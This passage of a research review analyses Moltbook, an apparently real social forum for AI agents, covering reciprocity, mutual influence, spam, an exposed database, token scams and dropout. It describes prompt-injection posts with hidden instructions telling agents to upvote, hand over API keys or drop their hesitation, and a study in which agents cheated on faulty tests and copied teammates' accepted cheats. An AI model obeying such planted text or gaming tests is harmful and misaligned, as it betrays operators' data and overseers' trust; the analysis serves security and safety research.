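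*Form Without Function* found that the agent that started a thread never returned to it in 91.4 percent of threads with comments, compared with roughly 60 to 70 percent on Reddit. The paper attributes this to the checklist agents followed on each visit, which had no step for checking replies. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist to make answering replies the first priority. In the four days of data after the change, agents took part in 12.7 percent of the threads they had started, slightly down from 13.1 percent before. This result doesn't support the paper's explanation, but four days is too short to rule it out.

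The first comment usually arrived fast, after a median of 24 seconds in Holtz's data and 55 seconds in *Form Without Function*. This speed doesn't show that the agents ignored the posts. *Form Without Function* treats it as incompatible with reading, which would be right for a person, but a language model can read a post and write a paragraph in seconds. An agent was also nearly always about to arrive. If 6,000 agents each visit every four hours, one arrives about every 2.4 seconds.

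Many of the agents' messages were too generic to be much of an answer to a particular post. Holtz found that 34.1 percent of messages were exact duplicates, and that seven templates made up 16.1 percent of everything on the forum. One template, which began "this hits different", appeared 1,557 times.

It is harder to tell how many of the other comments were real answers. *Form Without Function* used a program trained on human debates and social media, and found that 64.6 percent of comments neither supported, contradicted nor rephrased what they replied to, while only 0.01 percent contradicted it. The second figure is hard to believe, since objections like the one to "The Nightly Build" aren't difficult to find. A program that misses objections may well miss other kinds of answer too, such as questions, which neither support nor contradict anything.

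The paper also reports that comments shared very few words with the posts they answered, although it gives the overlap as 3.2 percent in one place and 0.69 percent in another. This measure divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either, so even a relevant comment can score low. If a post has 100 distinct words and a comment has 18, of which 9 are also in the post, the overlap is 9 ÷ 109, or about 8 percent.

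### Who wrote back?

To measure reciprocity, researchers draw an arrow from each commenter to the agent it answered. The example thread has four arrows: B to A, C to A, D to A and A to B. B's second comment adds no new arrow. A and B answered each other, so two of the four arrows are returned and reciprocity is 50 percent.

Holtz found reciprocity of 19.7 percent on Moltbook, below the 30 to 70 percent he cites for some human social networks. Later studies found far less. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, combined ten public datasets covering the first month and got 2.9 percent, and *Form Without Function* got 3.3 percent. The four studies in the table differ in which comments they count.

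| Study | Days covered | Comments that count | Reciprocity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 | All | 19.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 | All | 4.1 |
| *Let There Be Claws* | 12 | Direct comments on posts | About 1 |
| Li | 14 | Comments on another agent's post | 1.09 |

The last two studies count only links from a commenter to the author of the post. By that rule, the example thread has no reciprocity, because A answered B under A's own post. It would have counted as reciprocal only if A had also commented on a post by B.

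Chance alone would make about 0.2 percent of the links in Holtz's network run both ways, and about 0.013 percent of those in Li's, which has more agents and relatively fewer links between them. The actual share is about 100 times the chance level in Holtz's network and about 80 times in Li's, so the two are fairly similar by this measure. Busy accounts explain some of the excess, because an agent that comments on nearly everybody will return many contacts without recognizing anyone.

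Spam lowered the later figures. Four accounts wrote about 30 percent of the comments in Li's collection, nearly all of them on 5 February, and most of the agents they commented on probably never replied. Zhang and colleagues' data also include that day. Li also had only 11.6 percent of the comments from those two weeks, and a missing comment can make an exchange look one-sided.

So 1 percent is probably too low for the agents that were actually taking part. Holtz's figure is from before the flood, when the forum was small and agents could most easily return contact, but it is still below his range for humans.

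Zhang and colleagues also found that the quarter of agents that wrote most about consciousness and autonomy had 38 percent fewer partners than the quarter just below them. They call this a paradox, but it could result from accounts that post a lot and comment little, like RosaBot, which kept publishing nearly the same post about dying between sessions.

### First contacts and shrinking replies

Li also examined how agents first met. Of 67,836 first contacts, 85.9 percent were comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and 0.8 percent came through a mention. Li concludes that agents met through the feed and did not seek one another out. This is likely, since agents had instructions to read the feed, but the categories depend on votes, and the data don't show how an agent reached a post. For example, an agent that looked up another's profile and commented on its latest post would also count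 as having met it through the feed.

Li's other measure is the half-life of average word count, meaning the number of levels into a thread it takes for the average to fall by half. The half-life was 0.58 levels in threads started by accounts with irregular timing, which Li treats as a sign of human influence, and 0.72 in threads started by regular accounts. Li describes this as an "intrinsic forgetting mechanism" in AI dialogue, but word counts don't measure how quickly a thread loses its theme.

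| Level | Words, irregular accounts' threads | Words, regular accounts' threads |
|---|---|---|
| Post | 119 | 67 |
| Comment | 65 | 68 |
| Reply to a comment | 16 | 38 |

A short reply can still be entirely on topic. The half-lives also don't fit the word counts well. With a half-life of 0.72 levels, comments in the regular accounts' threads should average about 26 words, but they averaged 68. Only 267 of Li's threads included a reply to a comment.

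*Form Without Function* provides slightly better evidence of fading. Deeper in a thread, a larger share of comments were unrelated to the previous message, and a larger share only rephrased it. That result relies on the same program that detected almost no disagreement. A better test would compare the meaning of each reply with that of the original post.

### A forum much like Reddit, except for the votes

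In aggregate, Moltbook looked a lot like a human forum. De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents up to 6 October 2026. They excluded 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of the comments they had stored. Among the remaining posts, a few got enormous numbers of comments and most got hardly any, and a few submolts held most of the posts. New comments tailed off as a post aged, much as they do on Twitter, and this pattern held for posts from each month between February and August.

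All of these patterns could arise without conversation. Moltbook's feed can rank posts by score, so more agents see posts that are already popular. This could make a few posts hugely popular regardless of what agents thought of them. In Holtz's network, a chain of about three contacts linked most pairs of agents, but he notes that networks without any social interaction can have equally short chains.

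The clearest difference was in voting. On Reddit, the average number of upvotes grows roughly in proportion to the number of comments. On Moltbook it grew more slowly:

average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

A thread with ten times as many comments as another had about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

According to *Form Without Function*, agents voted little because their checklist included commenting but not voting, at least until March. This may explain why votes were scarce, but not the exponent. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents that were simply less inclined to vote would give fewer upvotes to threads of every size, and the exponent would still be 1. They tested four other explanations, including that large threads attract more downvotes (which made up only 0.3 percent of votes) and that votes stop arriving before comments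 do. The exponent stayed between 0.755 and 0.873 throughout.

Repeat commenters may also explain why comments outgrow votes. An account is supposed to vote only once on a post but can comment many times, and *Form Without Function* counted 58,747 cases of an agent leaving five or more comments in somebody else's thread. If these cases are more common in large threads, comments would grow faster than votes. People on Reddit also comment repeatedly, so agents would have to do it more than people do for this to explain a difference between the two.

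### Did reading others change what agents wrote?

Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether the agents influenced one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found almost no influence, while *MoltNet* concludes that agents "respond strongly to social rewards" and adopt the norms of their communities.

The socialization study used a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. With these lists, Li and colleagues ran three tests on individual agents:

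- They compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts, for agents with at least ten. Most agents changed little, and they moved in no common direction and no closer to the forum's average.
- They divided each agent's posts into groups of, for example, ten and picked out the most and least upvoted 30 percent. The next group was no closer to the successful posts than it was when they shuffled the scores at random.
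- They took around twenty posts from before and after an agent commented on somebody else's post. The agent's writing moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day.

They also asked on the forum which of its agents were influential. The agents who replied didn't agree on anyone and made up some of their references.

Feng and colleagues compared what each agent posted before and after its most upvoted post. Agents with the most karma published about 60 percent of their posts after that post. Of 9,214 agents with a usable profile description, 71 percent wrote posts that were less like the description after their most upvoted post than before it. Feng and colleagues interpret this as upvotes pulling agents away from their stated characters.

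Both sets of measurements can be right, because a change that follows a popular post may have another cause. *MoltNet* shows that agents drifted away from their descriptions during their first week in any case, so the posts before almost any moment in such an agent's history will match its description better than the posts after it. The socialization study uses shuffled scores to guard against this kind of coincidence. Feng and colleagues could run a similar check by replacing each agent's most upvoted post with one of its posts chosen at random.

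The two studies also measured different changes. One measured how far agents moved from their profiles, and the other measured whether they moved closer to the posts that earned upvotes. An agent that drifts in no particular direction will move away from its profile without getting closer to those posts.

The 60 percent figure has a similar problem. If the second of an agent's ten posts is its most popular, 80 percent of its posts come afterward, whether or not it noticed the upvotes. On Moltbook, an agent's most popular post may often have been an early one. The share also fell to about 35 percent by the middle of the karma ranking, so many agents published less after their most popular post than before it.

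The socialization study could still have missed a small or brief effect. More than half of all posts had no upvotes, so the most and least upvoted posts in a group must often have been tied. An agent with twenty posts before a comment and twenty after it was unusually prolific, and many such accounts were posting token commands, which stay the same whatever the accounts read. Any of these accounts left in the data would pull the average toward no effect. The tests also looked only for changes in agents' posts, but agents would mostly have reacted to others in comments.

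*MoltNet*'s evidence on norms is mixed. Feng and colleagues used a language model to look for recurring kinds of post in 189 submolts and found at least one clear pattern in 130 of them. But a script or a submolt's name can produce such a pattern without any agent learning from another. *Form Without Function* found that 92.5 percent of the communities it tested covered nearly every topic, and that the travel community contained nothing about travel.

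The complaints about spam are more convincing evidence of influence. When token commands flooded the forum, agents wrote about it in submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency. Feng and colleagues found 886 such posts, 305 of them complaints. One agent wrote that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the data format of the commands). These agents had presumably read the feed and written something they would not have written otherwise. Feng and colleagues also found more hostile comments under hostile posts, 13.7 percent compared with 3.6 percent, although a quarrelsome subject could explain both.

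The agents most likely responded to what was in their prompts and retained very little of it. A model whose prompt contains a feed full of spam will naturally write about spam. Twenty posts later the feed has changed, and after the session ends the agent has only what it saved in its memory files. This would explain both the complaints that *MoltNet* found and the near absence of influence in the socialization study. It also fits the earlier study of recommendation algorithms, which found that general popularity predicted an agent's next submolt better than the agent's own past choices did.

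*Form Without Function* reports that instructions had a more visible effect on agents than other agents did. On 8 February, Moltbook limited what new accounts could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell by 88 percent. The checklist of about 1 March included the instruction "Do NOT post just because it's been a while," and daily posts fell by 48 percent. The first drop is partly mechanical, since a website can block an agent's comments without changing what the agent tries to do. The second is more interesting because the change was only a sentence for the model to read. But posting had jumped by 160 percent after another change a few days earlier, so some of the drop may have been a return to normal.

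### Cheating that spread between teammates

Agents can influence one another strongly in other settings. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (November 2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and an agent could honestly report the fault instead.

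Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece labeled accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents that saw them still cheated. Behavior varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

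Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. Vaid placed one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

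A team like this differs from Moltbook in several ways. Vaid's agents had a problem to solve, and the teammate's cheat solved it. Most Moltbook posts contain nothing the reader needs for a task, though "The Nightly Build" was an exception. The team file was about the agent's own problem, while a forum feed mixes dozens of subjects. An "accepted" label is also a much clearer signal than Moltbook's votes, which most comments never received. Vaid looked only at the next piece of work, whereas the socialization study averaged over many later posts.

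One of Vaid's experiments more closely resembles a Moltbook agent's situation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem moved on to a new problem, where they couldn't see teammates' code. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of them cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39 percent cheated, which is only slightly above the rate for agents that had seen no cheat. A Moltbook agent starting a new session is in much the same position, because it too relies mainly on notes.

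## What harm came of connecting the agents?

Moltbook left its database open during its first few days, so strangers could read private messages and email addresses and could post as any agent. Spam overwhelmed the comments. People who bought a cryptocurrency named after the forum when its price peaked, and kept it, lost nearly everything they had paid. Security researchers worried more that an agent would follow instructions in a post to hand over its operator's passwords. They had good reason to think this could happen, but none of the studies of the forum reports a case.

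An agent that reads a malicious post may mistake it for an instruction and act on it when nobody is watching. It may already have access to its operator's email, files and passwords, along with tools for sending them elsewhere. On Reddit, someone who writes a malicious post has to trick a person into typing in a password or sending money.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls the problem structural, because "one bot's output becomes another bot's input", and warns that a single malicious post could spread through the whole forum. To spread that way, the post would have to make agents repeat it as well as obey it, but agents on Moltbook generally picked up very little from one another.

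### The open database

On 31 January, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* revealed the problem. Jamieson O'Reilly, the hacker who also obtained a verified account in Grok's name, had found it and demonstrated it to the reporters. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media then independently confirmed that the database exposed the agents' keys.

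Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases for websites. A site that uses Supabase normally includes a key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. This is safe if the site also sets rules, called row-level security, that limit what someone with the key can read or change. Moltbook had not set these rules, so anyone with the key could read and change all of its data.

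The security company Wiz found the same hole independently, within minutes of starting to browse the site. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists what was inside:

- 1.5 million API keys, each of which let its holder post and send messages as that agent
- 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's models in plain text

Most of the email addresses probably didn't belong to operators. Neowin reported 35,000 operators' addresses and another 29,631 from people who had signed up for a planned developer product. But the database listed only about 17,000 operators. If the 35,000 includes the sign-ups, about 5,400 addresses would have belonged to operators, which is plausible because some operators had no address on file.

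Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook secured the agents' keys at 23:29 and the private messages at 00:13. At 00:31, Wiz found that anyone could still edit any post, and changed one to prove it. Moltbook blocked this 13 minutes later and had secured the remaining tables by 01:00. Wiz considered the ability to edit posts more dangerous than the leak, because someone could have hidden an instruction in a popular post that thousands of agents would read.

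Moltbook also reset every agent's key during the shutdown that Li later used to test who was posting. The reset made any stolen Moltbook keys useless, but it did not affect the OpenAI keys in the private messages. Owners had to replace those themselves, and some may not have known about the leak.

We don't know whether anyone malicious accessed the database before O'Reilly, 404 Media and Wiz did. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed, and no report shows that a criminal copied the database or used a stolen key.

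Schlicht left the coding to AI and had announced on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for Moltbook. Wiz says it often finds exposed keys in sites built this way, and traces this case to one setting. A programmer who had set up the database by hand would have been more likely to know that the rules existed, although experienced programmers also leave databases open.

### How many operators were there?

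Dividing 1.5 million agents by 17,000 operators gives about 88 agents each. Wiz concluded that the forum was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The average is misleading because a few people registered very large numbers of agents. Without the million registrations credited to Nagli, who wrote Wiz's report, the average would be about 29 agents per operator.

*Form Without Function* found that 99.99 percent of the X accounts linked to agents were linked to exactly one. A person can have several X accounts, so some people may still have run many agents. But the typical operator seems to have run only one, and the huge total number of agents came from names a script had registered.

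Some of the fleets did post. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 3,734 of the 27,270 agents they checked, or 13.7 percent. One group had 141 numbered names, and another operation posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times under 136 names. The share of agents that belonged to fleets is probably lower than 13.7 percent, because that figure includes agents that had only replied to themselves.

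### How much of the text was malicious?

Estimates range from 1.5 to 18.4 percent, mainly because researchers counted different things. *When Agents Talk* gives the lowest. Manik and Wang (2026) give the highest in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, where they looked for any language that urges the reader to act. Riegler and Gautam (2026), two researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, reported 2.6 percent in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, which they finished on the forum's fourth day.

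| Study | Sample | What counts | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts, 28 January to 13 February | Scams, theft of passwords or keys, harmful commands | 1.5 |
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts, 28 to 31 January | Embedded instructions meant to manipulate agents | 2.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, to 5 February | Text matching patterns for seven kinds of attack | 3 to 4 |
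| *Form Without Function* | 2.5 million posts and comments, to 9 March | Scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse | 7.2 |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | Words such as "run", "should" or "how to" | 18.4 |

Riegler and Gautam's 2.6 percent amounts to 506 posts. The worst offender, an account called thehackerman, made 60 posts, nearly all identical, with hidden instructions for agents to upvote the post and follow an account. An agent that obeyed would have helped a spammer gain karma, which is annoying but much less serious than giving away a password.

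Their abstract also attributes 61 percent of attempts to get agents to run Moltbook commands and 86 percent of "manipulation content" to one malicious account. These percentages represent 17 of 28 comments and 18 of 21. The account, named after Adolf Hitler, told agents that their hesitation was only trained compliance. Riegler said in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the agents "were instructed to have this behaviour". He is very likely right that humans gave such instructions, given the account's name.

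The report overstates the danger in two places. It concludes that manipulation between agents is effective, but it counted attempts, not how many agents obeyed. It also calls the silent majority of the 1.5 million registered agents a "dormant botnet" that someone could activate, but most of those registrations had no working agent behind them.

*When Agents Talk* is the most careful of these studies in labeling posts malicious. The security company 10a Labs had a language model sort the posts, and a cybersecurity expert then reviewed those flagged as malicious, leaving 3,378. One asked, "What are some of your secret API keys?" Others urged agents to install untrusted software or offered free access to a model through a stranger's server, which could then read everything the agent sent.

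The study's better-known figure is that 18.28 percent of posts were harmful. About 70 percent of these were in a category called "manipulative", which covers flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric. Human reviewers disagreed with the model most often in this category, so the overall figure is much less reliable than the count of malicious posts.

The malicious posts came from fewer people than the total suggests. Two accounts wrote all the posts in the largest group, which promoted a trading scam. Another group, which linked to cryptocurrency scams, comes to about 112 posts from 112 accounts. One post per account looks like a single campaign using many names.

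*When Agents Talk* also found 1,884 posts by Hackerclaw and thehackerman that contained hidden instructions, all from 31 January. These can't be in the malicious category, because so many near-identical posts would have formed its largest group by far. Adding them raises the share of malicious posts from 1.5 to 2.3 percent, close to Riegler and Gautam's figure.

The 7.2 percent figure in *Form Without Function* is less convincing. Its software compared each post and comment with examples that people and a language model had labeled, and classified nearly half of the text about economics as malicious. It may have treated a lot of ordinary cryptocurrency talk as fraud. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. The shares given for each subject imply a total of about 241,000 malicious items, but the paper reports 179,136.

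About 2 percent is therefore a reasonable estimate for malicious posts in the first weeks. This is enough for an active agent to meet them often. If an agent reads *n* posts picked at random, its chance of seeing at least one malicious post is:

chance = 1 − 0.98^*n*

An agent that reads 25 posts on a visit has about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one malicious post. Over six visits in a day, the chance is about 95 percent. The real chance was probably lower on most days, because malicious posts came in bursts.

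### Did the agents warn one another or obey?

Manik and Wang found that agents gave warnings more often under posts that urged action than under other posts. The researchers identified warnings by words such as "unsafe", "risky" and "don't do this". Insults were rare under both kinds of post. Manik and Wang describe the warnings as a rudimentary form of social regulation, which agents produced without a moderator.

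The finding is plausible, and the commenter who questioned the trust model in "The Nightly Build" is a good example. But the word list is too crude to identify dangerous advice. A post saying that agents should rest more would count as urging action. A security discussion is also likely to contain "run" in the post and "unsafe" in the replies, whether or not any agent is correcting another. And a warning may come from the caution that companies train into their models, in which case the norm would have existed before the agents were connected.

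Zhang and colleagues sorted the replies to posts that their software had flagged as attacks. Of these replies, 7.5 percent were warnings or reports, 4.9 percent went along with the attack and 17 percent discussed it as philosophy. They worry that agents treat a threat as an interesting idea, though discussing a manifesto is harmless in itself. The replies also don't show how many agents obeyed, because an agent that writes "I will do it" in a comment may do nothing else, and an agent could obey without replying.

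The Decoder reported that security researchers got more than 1,000 agents to respond to a harmless test.

Experiments outside Moltbook suggest that agents can reveal personal details without being attacked. In one example from *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of privacy among agents, a neutral opening post asked for nothing sensitive, but early replies included a user's name, age, employer and health information, and later agents added family history. Under hostile pressure, agents leaked details even when instructed to leave them out. Moltbook's agents, many of which had their operators' private chats in their prompts, could plausibly have done the same.

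Searches of the public posts found limited evidence that agents had leaked private information. Zhang and colleagues report 572 matches for the pattern of an API key. *Form Without Function* searched a much larger collection and found 38 different strings that looked like keys or access tokens. The researchers confirmed none of them as working, though some may have worked when posted and stopped working before they were tested. The search also found 1,237 different email addresses, some of which their owners may have wanted to make public.

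We know that agents read malicious posts and that some of them would act on a stranger's post, but we don't have a documented case in which an operator lost money or files because of a post on Moltbook. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, because the evidence would be in a log on the operator's computer. *When Agents Talk* did not try to measure such losses. The best-known case of an agent embarrassing its operator, the unrequested dating profile on MoltMatch, happened without a malicious post.

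### The flood of 5 February

Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 32.4 percent of the comments that Li examined for signs of bot farming (131,399 of 405,707). They posted nearly all of these comments on 5 February, averaging more than one per second between them.

Li's collection was missing most of the forum's comments, so the four accounts' share of the total could be quite different. *Form Without Function* found 2.2 million comments on a single day between 4 and 6 February.

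The timing of the comments suggests that one person ran all four accounts. At least two of the accounts commented on each of 877 posts, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that a script worked through a list of posts and commented from each account in turn.

Li also reports, as evidence against this, that the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. This is weak evidence, since one person with a language model can make comments as varied as they like. Li's measurements may even be evidence for it. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, two comments from the same account scored 0.157 on average, and two from different accounts scored 0.160. Comments from different accounts among the four were therefore about as similar as comments from the same account, as we would expect if one program wrote them all.

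The accounts also wrote about similar topics. Three of them wrote posts about AI awakening or autonomy that were among the four highest-scoring in Zhang and colleagues' data, with between 585,886 and 730,708 points each. The most likely explanation is that one operator ran the accounts or a few people shared a script. Moltbook could perhaps settle the question from its records of where the requests came from.

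Those scores also weaken one of Zhang and colleagues' main findings, that posts containing attacks scored six times higher than others. Their software classed all four top posts as attacks. Even if every attack it found had been a post, these four would account for at least 56 percent of all points given to attack posts. Somebody had inflated the votes on a few posts, and agents were probably not rewarding attacks in general.

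The flood stopped after a day. Moltbook's limits on new accounts came three days later, so they weren't the reason. The flood mostly harmed the forum, where real replies became harder to find, and operators who paid for their agents to read the comments.

### MOLT and the other tokens

Cryptocurrency came up in 3,830 (19.3 percent) of the posts that Riegler and Gautam studied. Some announced new tokens, such as SHELLRAISER and SHIPYARD. Another 198 matched patterns typical of a pump-and-dump, in which promoters talk up a token's price and then sell to the people they persuaded. Ordinary enthusiasm for a token sounds much the same, so these matches don't prove fraud.

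It is also unclear how much money was transferred because of the posts. *Form Without Function* found posts mentioning 12,470 different addresses on Ethereum, a major cryptocurrency network, and 3,529 of those addresses had been active. But in a random sample of transactions, several had taken place well before the post that mentioned the address.

MOLT, the token that made the news, appeared alongside the forum. NDTV reported that its price rose more than 7,000 percent in a short time. It also reported that the token had no official connection to Moltbook and that there was no evidence of a financial link. DL News' *What is Moltbook?* reports that MOLT's market value reached $93 million before the price fell 75 percent. An undated price page, Zerion's *Moltbook (MOLT)*, lists the value as $1.41 million, 98.5 percent below the peak.

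Investors lost less than the fall of about $92 million in market value. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and many holders had paid much less than the peak price. Some sold in time and made money. Anyone who bought at the peak and held until the price fell to the figure on Zerion's page lost nearly everything they had put in.

The agents themselves did little to promote MOLT. Zhang and colleagues found that only 35 of 137,485 posts up to 5 February explicitly discussed it. The excitement was mostly on X, where people shared screenshots of the forum. Traders would probably have bought the token even if humans had written every post.

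## Did the forum last, and what kept it going?

Moltbook was still running in October 2026, eight months after its launch, with about 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day. De Marzo and colleagues found, however, that the number of agents active in a week had fallen more than tenfold by 6 October, from a peak of about 124,000 during the launch. At most about 12,000 agents were therefore writing some 70,000 posts a week, or about six each.

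Hardly any new agents arrived between mid-June and early October. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) counted 181,585 agents that had posted or commented by 15 June. De Marzo and colleagues counted 184,909 by 6 October, an increase of about 30 per day.

All these totals are slightly uncertain. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) collected 3.25 million posts up to 31 July, but Moltbook's counter had already shown 3.30 million on 7 June. The counter includes posts that Moltbook later deleted.

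### Most accounts stopped within days

*The Lobster Tank* reports that 64.5 percent of 41,068 agents posted on only one day, and 838 (about 2 percent) were active for 15 days or more. Other studies measured dropout differently.

| Study | Accounts counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lobster Tank* | 41,068 over 23 days | 64.5% posted on one day only |
| *Let There Be Claws* | 15,082 over 12 days | 59.2% lasted less than an hour |
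| Li | 629 regular posters from the first ten days | 75.4% posted nothing in the next four |
| *Form Without Function* | 53,809 with at least five posts or comments, over 40 days | 92.7% had stopped |

*Let There Be Claws* found that the median time between an account's first action and its last was two and a half minutes. For an agent that followed the four-hour rule and wrote something on its second visit, that time would have been at least four hours, so most accounts probably posted when their operators set them up and never again.

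The last two results in the table are weaker than they look. *Form Without Function* counts an agent as stopped after two days of silence, so its count of stopped agents includes some that posted only occasionally. Li suggests that the regular posters who vanished were experiments that their operators had abandoned, but four days is a short time to wait for them to come back.

The security shutdown may also have removed many agents. *Form Without Function* describes the largest group of agents to stop, last active around 1 and 2 February, as a wave that arrived during the growth spurt and didn't stay. But the agents' keys were reset at about the same time, so some may have gone silent only because nobody reconnected them.

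Comments fell too, though sources differ on when. *The Lobster Tank* dates the collapse to 5 February, but in the much larger crawl in *Form Without Function*, daily comments peaked between 4 and 6 February. The 5 February collapse probably reflects a gap in the scraping. By 11 or 12 February, comments had dropped below 10,000 a day.

Chen and colleagues found that the average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 to 1.7 in under two weeks. They compare this with online courses, where engagement typically falls by 50 to 70 percent over four to six weeks. They suggest that agents return to their main jobs as the novelty fades, and may lack the sense of belonging that keeps people in a community. It seems more likely that the novelty wore off for the operators, since an agent on a timer will keep visiting until somebody changes its instructions or turns it off. The drop is also a little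 exaggerated because the newest posts had had less time to collect comments.

### Registered, verified and active

When Meta bought the forum in March, the forum claimed to have 2.8 million agents, just under 200,000 of them verified by humans, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’* (2026). By June the totals had risen only slightly, to about 2.9 million agents, 206,839 of them verified.

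Nearly all the agents that wrote anything were verified. Lai and colleagues found an X account attached to 176,572 of the 181,946 agents in their records, or 97 percent. The 2.7 million unverified agents had therefore written almost no posts or comments. About 30,000 verified agents had apparently never written anything either. The number of agents active in a typical week in October was at most 6 percent of the number verified in June.

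### OpenAI hires Steinberger and Meta buys the forum

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenClaw would remain open source with OpenAI's support, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Tom's Guide reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also been interested in hiring Steinberger.

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed price and hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr. The seller appears to have been Octane AI, Schlicht's shopping-assistant company, since the law firm Goodwin (2026) says it advised Octane AI on the deal.

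Meta said publicly that the deal would open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In an internal post, which Axios obtained and The Decoder quoted, Meta's Vishal Shah valued Moltbook as a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners".

It makes sense to want a registry that links agents to their owners, because a shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know whom the agent is buying for. That need has little to do with religions or manifestos, so the purchase isn't evidence that Meta saw a society on the forum. But the registry Meta bought was fairly basic, since humans had claimed few of the registered agents and a claim proved little.

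The Decoder reported that existing customers could keep using Moltbook temporarily, and agents were still posting there seven months later. The Next Web noted in March that Meta had not said whether the forum would lead to a consumer product. Meta's purchase did not reverse the decline in activity.

### How the agents' writing narrowed

Lai and colleagues looked for semantic collapse, in which AI-generated text covers a narrower and narrower range of meanings. They combined three collections with 13.5 million posts and comments. They then selected 30,076 agents that had written at least ten times, at fairly regular intervals, with at most one gap longer than a week. Even among these, only 7,646 were active in two or more calendar weeks.

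The researchers converted the texts to lists of numbers, as in the socialization study, and measured the distances between them. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and two unrelated posts by different Reddit users have a distance of about 0.89. The researchers calculated three averages for each agent in each week:

- **Variety:** the average distance between every pair of the agent's own texts.
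- **Distance from other agents:** the average distance from each text to the five most similar texts by other agents that week.
- **Distance from people:** the same calculation with Reddit posts and comments from that month.

Suppose an agent writes three posts in a week, and the three pairs of posts are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 apart. Its variety is 0.5, about average for the agents that stayed on the forum for eight weeks.

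| Measure | Agents | Reddit users | Agents' weekly change over their first four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | 0.49 | 0.79 | −0.013 |
| Distance from other agents (for Reddit users, from other users) | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.0024 |
| Distance from people | 0.47 | 0.43 | +0.0009 |

Agents became more repetitive over time, but most of the difference from Reddit users was there from the start. An agent's variety fell by about 0.04 on average between its first and fourth weeks, while the gap between agents and people was 0.30. Part of that gap may come from Reddit's wider range of subjects. The Reddit users in the study wrote in 34,178 communities, while most Moltbook posts were in one.

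The evidence that agents grew more like one another is weaker. Of 2,612 agents observed for at least four weeks, 65 percent became less varied, but only 45 percent moved closer to other agents. The average distance from other agents still fell slightly.

To check that age was the cause, the researchers also compared older and younger agents in the same week. The older ones were less varied, so a change that affected the whole forum at once, such as a new model, can't explain the decline in variety.

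### Why the text grows alike

Agents start out similar partly because they run on similar models. Lai and colleagues cite a study of more than 70 language models that found they gave similar answers and attributed this to the training that makes models helpful and well behaved. That training tends to favor a few typical answers over many unusual ones.

An agent's files and feed can then narrow its writing further. If it posts about memory and records the post in its notes, its next prompt contains those notes along with other agents' posts about memory, and it will probably write about memory again. Unless something new gets into the prompt, the agent is working mostly from text that it or other agents have already written. In an extreme case, RosaBot kept announcing its own death.

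### What operators changed

In July and August 2026, Lai and colleagues interviewed eleven operators. Some ran agents that ranked near the top for both variety and distance from other agents, and others ran more typical ones. All eleven were men, and eight worked in technology. The researchers call them users A to K.

Several operators had noticed the repetition. User H said that for a while his agent gave identical replies to different posts. User J saw the same agents talking to one another, but he was promoting a business and didn't much mind what his agent said as long as it earned karma and avoided the spam filter. User F preferred consistency because he didn't want unpleasant surprises.

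Users who wanted variety gave their agents new material. User A had started his agent on food affordability, a concern from his volunteer work, and broadened its subject to finance when its replies became repetitive. User E talked with his agent about books and philosophy, which he called giving it "a library card". User C, an artist, advised feeding an agent "something that is not about AI" and gave his own theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs.

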